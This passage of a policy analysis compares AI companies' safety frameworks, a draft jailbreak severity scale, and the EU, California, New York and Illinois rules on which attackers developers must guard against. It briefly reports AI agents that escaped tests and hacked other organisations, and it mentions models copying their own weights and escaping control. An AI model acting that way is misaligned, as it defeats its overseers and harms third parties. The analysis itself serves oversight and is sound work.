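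*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent. OpenAI scored 33 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

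Several of the lowest scores concern whether outsiders can test a claim. No company scored above 10 percent for setting measurable targets for deployment safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent. For risk modeling, or working out how a threat leads to harm, Meta scored 41 percent, xAI scored 31 percent, and the other ten companies scored between 4 and 29 percent. Ten of the 12 companies scored 10 percent or less for tracking changes outside the model, such as attackers becoming more capable.

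Companies did better at explaining how hard they would push a model in capability tests to match a real attacker. OpenAI scored 90 percent and Anthropic and Microsoft 75 percent, although five others scored zero. This makes the vagueness about safeguards harder to excuse, because a company that can estimate what an attacker could get out of a model without safeguards should be able to say what the same attacker could do against a model with them.

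Stelling and colleagues scored whether a framework contains a commitment, not the quality of the commitment, so their study is a good guide to what companies have written down but not to how safe they are. The researchers deliberately set a standard that no company was likely to meet. OpenAI scored 75 percent for describing what its deployment safeguards should achieve, even though its framework mentions attackers only as examples.

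This assessment puts Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while other assessments, which consider more than the frameworks, rank Google DeepMind higher. The researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which is not the current version. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third.

G42's framework shows that a company can name state attackers in a security goal. At one of its levels, G42 wants theft to be highly unlikely even by "state sponsored" organisations, though stating this goal doesn't show that G42 could achieve it.

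### A severity scale for jailbreaks

In 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It wants developers and governments to be able to discuss them in consistent terms. The score depends on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different targets or types of attack does it work on?
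- How much effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- How easily can attackers find or obtain it?

The scale distinguishes help for novices from help for experts. A jailbreak gets the top mark on the first question if it greatly speeds up experts' work. Anthropic also separates hacking skill from skill in using language models. But it doesn't specify an attacker's budget, team size or time, and it doesn't mention states as a separate case.

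The answers depend on the attacker. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero for ease of discovery. That makes sense for hobbyists, but a state could pay specialists for those months and keep the result secret. The scale could therefore give a fairly low rating to the kind of jailbreak a state is most likely to have. Anthropic can raise a rating if it thinks the formula underestimates the danger, but this helps only if Anthropic considers such an attacker and knows about the jailbreak.

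The baseline is unclear for the same reason. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak lets a model find Log4Shell, a software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects it. An intelligence agency with its own secret tools might have gained less from the jailbreak even in 2021. The scale is useful for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, but it can't show whether a safeguard is strong enough against a particular attacker.

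### Would more detail help attackers?

Companies have a serious reason to keep some details private. Anthropic redacted the public version of its 2025 safeguards report, partly to withhold information "that could enable threat actors". Publishing a list of the questions its classifiers handle badly, or of the steps in a weapons project where AI helps most, would be dangerous.

Companies have less reason to keep the whole description of the attacker secret than to withhold its sensitive details. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests companies can usefully publish broad categories of threat actors and the factors they used to assess them. It advises more care with detailed profiles, risk estimates for particular scenarios and specific routes to a weapon.

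Whether to publish an exact attacker budget is a borderline case. If a company said it had tested its safeguards against attackers with up to $30,000, someone with $50,000 might feel encouraged. But Anthropic already publishes its top bounty, which gives attackers a rough idea of what a jailbreak is worth. A company that still thinks the figure is too sensitive could publish a range and show the exact number to an auditor, much as the American nuclear regulator does with plant owners.

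### Would a fixed definition go out of date?

Anthropic writes in its current policy that AI is developing too fast for it to give "highly specific advance detail" about future tests and safeguards. Anthropic prefers to ask developers for strong arguments and let them choose their methods. It admits that developers may then have very different ideas of what a good argument is.

This is a good reason not to write a dollar figure into a policy meant to last for years. A budget that buys one jailbreak today might buy none next year, or dozens if AI systems learn to find them cheaply. But Anthropic could describe the assumed attacker in the Risk Report it publishes every three to six months, and explain any change. The U.S. AI Safety Institute similarly expects developers to keep updating their threat profiles.

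A vague label can go out of date too, and the public is less likely to notice. If a company starts to treat a weaker attacker as "realistic", the protection gets worse without any change in the wording. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that an explicit limit on acceptable risk makes it visible when a company lowers its standards.

### Can reviewers see what the public can't?

An independent reviewer could check the private details and tell the public whether they are adequate. Under Anthropic's current policy, independent reviewers of its Risk Reports must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. The reviewers receive the report with only the redactions Anthropic needs for legal reasons.

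Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days, including whether the report has enough information to assess the risks and whether the public redactions are justified. Reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish their criticisms. This is an improvement, since Stelling and colleagues had found that none of the 12 companies had committed not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

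A reviewer with this access could learn which attacker Anthropic assumed, if the report describes one, and whether the evidence fits that attacker. The policy also calls for Anthropic to spend some time answering reviewers' questions. It doesn't guarantee them the raw test records or a chance to run their own attacks on the safeguards, so they might have to rely on Anthropic's account of how skilled its testers were.

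The larger weakness is that Anthropic only has to arrange an outside review if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions are so extensive that readers can't meaningfully judge the conclusions. A model could help people make biological weapons without crossing that threshold, and Anthropic could then redact its description of the attacker without needing an outside review. The trust can request one anyway, but that review may be private.

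Anthropic's November 2026 announcement about the research threshold may not have met the first condition, because it concerned the company's overall progress rather than a particular model.

GovAI concludes that Anthropic will effectively be "grading its own homework" for now. Anthropic responds that few organisations are ready to do outside reviews, and GovAI replies that committing to work with them would encourage more to form. The policy does provide for an outside review about once a year, but it checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether it chose the right attacker.

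## Do European and American laws limit which attackers a developer may leave out?

Neither the EU's rules nor the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois list foreign states among the attackers a developer must stop. A developer that follows the EU's code of practice must protect its model weights against at least a well-funded criminal team and its own insiders, and justify the remaining risk to a regulator. The American laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but they don't expressly require the framework to name an attacker.

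### The EU's minimum thief

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks that come from those models' abilities. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how to do this in its chapter on safety and security.

The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Meta declined. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Even for signatories, following the Code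 isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

Each signatory has to set a "Security Goal" that specifies which threat actors its security should stop. The goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders and "other expected threat actors".

The Code defines the outsiders as comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They have major hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company. This definition is almost exactly RAND's OC3 class, except that RAND gives the budget in dollars. A company that planned only for lone professional hackers would therefore fall short of the Code's standard.

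Google's framework targeted only roughly that weaker attacker until April 2026, when Google added wording about insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors". The new wording is so close to the Code's that Google may well have had the Code in mind.

The Code's definition of insiders covers senior managers, senior researchers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, as well as AI models that copy their own weights. Carl, the indebted systems administrator from the earlier example, counts as an insider. Two months before the Code appeared, Anthropic excluded insiders with access to the weights from its ASL-3 security standard. A signatory can't make the same exclusion in its Security Goal.

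There is one broad exemption. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anybody can download.

### Can a signatory leave out states?

The Code doesn't define a state attacker or set a minimum level of protection against one. It can cover states only as "other expected threat actors", and a company has to decide which actors to expect partly by considering its models' current and probable future capabilities.

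The natural reading is that a company must include states if it expects them to try to steal its weights. Google would find it hard to deny that it expects this, because its framework accepts that state actors might want a model with strong cyber abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI have both caught state-backed groups using their products. A state that uses a model for espionage has an obvious reason to want a copy without safeguards, although the two companies could argue that using a model is different from stealing it.

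The Code doesn't specify how large a state operation a company's security must stop. Even a company that included states could therefore plan for the ordinary operations in RAND's OC4 class and leave out the top-priority ones in OC5.

A company that left states out altogether would have to show that the risk is still acceptable without protection against them. The Code requires signatories to make the risk from theft acceptable and to proceed with a model only if its overall risk is acceptable. Each company writes its own criteria, but they must include a safety margin in case safeguards fail.

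Some of the companies' reasons for excluding states meet this test better than others. Anthropic's 2025 reason could meet it for a weak enough model, because the risk from state theft may be acceptable if the model would give a state very little. Google's argument that society can adapt to stolen cyber abilities might also meet it, if Google had good evidence. Cost and feasibility are much weaker reasons, since a risk doesn't become acceptable because the defence is expensive or impossible. On a strict reading, a company that can't reduce an unacceptable risk has to restrict or withhold the model.

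The company must explain its reasoning in a Model Report, which the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, normally receives by the time the model goes on the market. The report has to contain:

- the Security Goal and how the company's security meets it
- how far that security follows relevant guidance, such as RAND's report on model weights
- a detailed justification for accepting the remaining risk
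- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold

The company can redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it. The public may get much less, because signatories publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. A company could therefore tell the regulator that it has excluded state attackers without telling the public.

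### Which jailbreakers and beneficiaries count?

For misuse of the product, the Code has no equivalent of the ten professionals. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking, but each company decides what is sufficient.

The company describes possible attackers in the risk scenarios it writes. Testers who measure what a model can do must be at least as good at getting help from it as the "misuse actors" in those scenarios. To meet this minimum, a company that included a state laboratory would need much stronger testers than one that wrote only about novices. The Code also requires state-of-the-art testing methods, so testers should be better than novices even if the scenarios include no one more capable.

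The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which is reasonable for a test but far less time than a patient state team could spend. Outside evaluators must normally test the model too.

The risk definitions make it harder to consider only novices, because a company that did so would probably miss half of each definition. CBRN risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", which mainly describes novices. It also includes significantly increasing the impact that attackers can achieve, which could apply to experts and states that can already make a weapon. The cyber definition has the same two parts and covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure.

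Signatories must also assess nuclear and radiological weapons, for which Anthropic's and OpenAI's voluntary frameworks set no separate thresholds. The Code's examples of suitable tests include "proxy evaluations for classified materials", which could partly address OpenAI's difficulty with classified information. A proxy might miss something important, but it would give a company some evidence about a danger that mostly involves states.

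### What can the Commission enforce?

The Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can request information, test a model, require stronger safeguards, and restrict or recall the model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

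The AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions, so it could persuade a company to add states to the attackers covered by its Security Goal without the public ever hearing about it.

The first formal cases may concern attacks by developers' own AI agents. Stanciuc reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (6 December 2026) that the Commission was preparing to investigate both companies because their AI agents had escaped from tests and hacked other organisations, though it had so far only requested information. The AI Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during testing.

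The answer could also affect protection against human thieves. States may be most interested in stealing models that a company is still testing, and a broad research exemption might weaken the legal duty to protect those models. But signatories of the Code promise to secure their models throughout development.

### California, New York and Illinois

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

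The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk by the harm and by what the model does. The model must materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also do at least one of three things:

- give "expert-level assistance" with making or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes with no meaningful human oversight
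- escape the control of its developer or user

The first of these describes the quality of the help, not who receives it. A model could meet the definition by giving expert-level help to either Ana, the laboratory technician in the earlier example, or a state weapons program.

The cyber part of the definition leaves out many human attackers. In the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, people still approved the main steps. If a similar group used a model to cause $2 billion in damage, the group's supervision would probably keep the attack outside this part of the definition. It would more likely cover an amateur who told an agent to attack a power company and then left it unsupervised.

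Information doesn't count towards a catastrophic risk if it is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of the same general kind. This exception covers information in a textbook, but not information available only from a rival's chatbot. It also doesn't cover information known only to a state laboratory, because secret research isn't public.

The law doesn't count lawful activity by the US federal government as a catastrophic risk. It makes no such exception for any other government, but it doesn't require developers to defend against foreign governments either.

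New York's RAISE Act has the same definition and exceptions, as the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) shows. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The table compares the two laws with the EU's rules.

| | EU Code of Practice and AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
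|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers named | For theft: a team of about ten professionals, insiders and other expected attackers | None; weights need protection from "internal or external parties" | Same as California |
| Harm threshold | No number | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Same as California |
| Exception for public information | None in the definitions of CBRN and cyber risk | Yes | Yes |
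| Deadline for reporting stolen weights | Five days after learning of the model's involvement | 15 days after discovery, but only if the theft leads to death or injury | 72 hours, with the same condition |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the American fines. The maximum fine is far higher in the EU, where a company with €20 billion in annual turnover could have to pay up to €600 million.

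Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that defines catastrophic risk almost identically, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent compliance audits, as *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties take effect later, according to Wilson Sonsini.

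### A legal reason to stay vague

California's law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards and protect unreleased weights. The law doesn't set a minimum strength for those safeguards.

A published promise therefore becomes a legal duty. A company may break the law if it writes that its security will stop state hackers and then installs weaker controls. Regulators will find a violation much harder to prove if the company promises only to stop "realistic" attackers, so a cautious lawyer would probably advise it not to mention state hackers. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

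Some provisions encourage developers to be more open. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. A developer that dropped an attacker it had previously named would probably have to explain why. Developers can redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must say what kind of information they removed and keep the unredacted text for five years.

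New York's law requires the framework to describe these subjects "in detail", a phrase California's law lacks. That will make it harder to describe a safeguard without mentioning whom it should stop. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act and might clarify how much detail companies must give.

### Could Washington override the states?

The federal government opposes many state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The White House's March 2026 policy framework recommended overriding state AI laws, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026).

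An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the states' rules stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. In July 2026 the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that federal legislation was unlikely in the near term and that the three states had effectively created a national standard. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* mentions bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that also focus on safety frameworks. A federal law that copied this approach would still let companies choose which attackers their safeguards target.

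### Voluntary frameworks and compliance documents

OpenAI has two frameworks. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation for managing the most serious risks, but the Frontier Governance Framework is the company's official framework under California's law and the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code. California's law therefore clearly requires OpenAI to follow the governance framework. It is less clear whether OpenAI must also follow the Preparedness Framework, although misleading statements about it could still be illegal.

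In the legal document, OpenAI takes most of its wording on cyber and CBRN risk from the Code, and its list of crimes a model might commit alone from California's law. OpenAI's threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses leaves out serious injuries, which California counts. A chemical attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 500 would therefore meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's. This probably makes little difference, because OpenAI also says the document covers catastrophic risks as California defines them.

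Harmful manipulation is a bigger problem. OpenAI's public document covers it because the Code lists it among the risks that every signatory must assess. OpenAI's description includes influence operations and election interference, which states often carry out. The Code requires measurable risk tiers for each listed risk, but the public document gives none for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand, but the Code requires tiers even if that is true. OpenAI may have included them in the full version for the AI Office.

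OpenAI's security section discusses insiders but no outside attacker, so the public can't check whether OpenAI has included even the ten professionals. This omission doesn't necessarily breach the Code, because the Security Goal belongs in the Model Report.

Anthropic also keeps its voluntary policy separate from its legal duties. It uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence, and says it handles specific legal thresholds in "separate compliance frameworks". An attack that killed 60 people could be catastrophic under California's law but far less severe than the harms the voluntary policy focuses on.

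The gap is wider under the Code, which requires Anthropic to assess cyberattacks, nuclear weapons and manipulation. None of these has its own threshold in the policy Anthropic calls voluntary, which also contains its recommendations about state attackers. That policy is Anthropic's best-known document, but readers can't rely on it alone to learn which attackers Anthropic must legally guard against.

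Google's voluntary framework is closer to the Code in some respects. It already has a level for harmful manipulation, and its security level for misuse covers similar thieves. But the framework only recommends that security level, whereas the Code requires signatories' actual security to meet their Security Goal.

### A release that stops only novices

Suppose a large developer that has signed the Code releases a new model. The model could help a science graduate make a known pathogen, and it could save a state laboratory years of work on a new one. The developer's classifiers stop the graduate but let the laboratory's narrow questions through. Its security stops only amateur hackers. The developer discloses all this in its published framework.

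In the EU, the security fails immediately because it doesn't cover the ten professionals or the insiders. If the company fixed this, it would still have to show that the danger from the state laboratory was acceptable. That would be very hard if the model saved the laboratory years, and the Commission could demand stronger safeguards or restrict the release. If the model barely helped the laboratory, safeguards aimed at novices might be enough.

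In California the company would probably be within the law. The state laboratory's project could count as a catastrophic risk, so the company would have to describe how it assesses and reduces that risk, but it could openly describe a weak approach. It would get into legal trouble if it told the public that its safeguards stopped every serious attacker, or if its framework promised to stop experts and the company didn't try. New York would expect a more detailed description. In Illinois an auditor would check compliance every year, but could probably not require the company to guard against a stronger attacker.

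Suppose the state steals the weights and uses them quietly. Under the Code, the company should report the theft to the AI Office within five days of learning about it. In California and New York, the company wouldn't have to report it as a critical safety incident until somebody died or got hurt.
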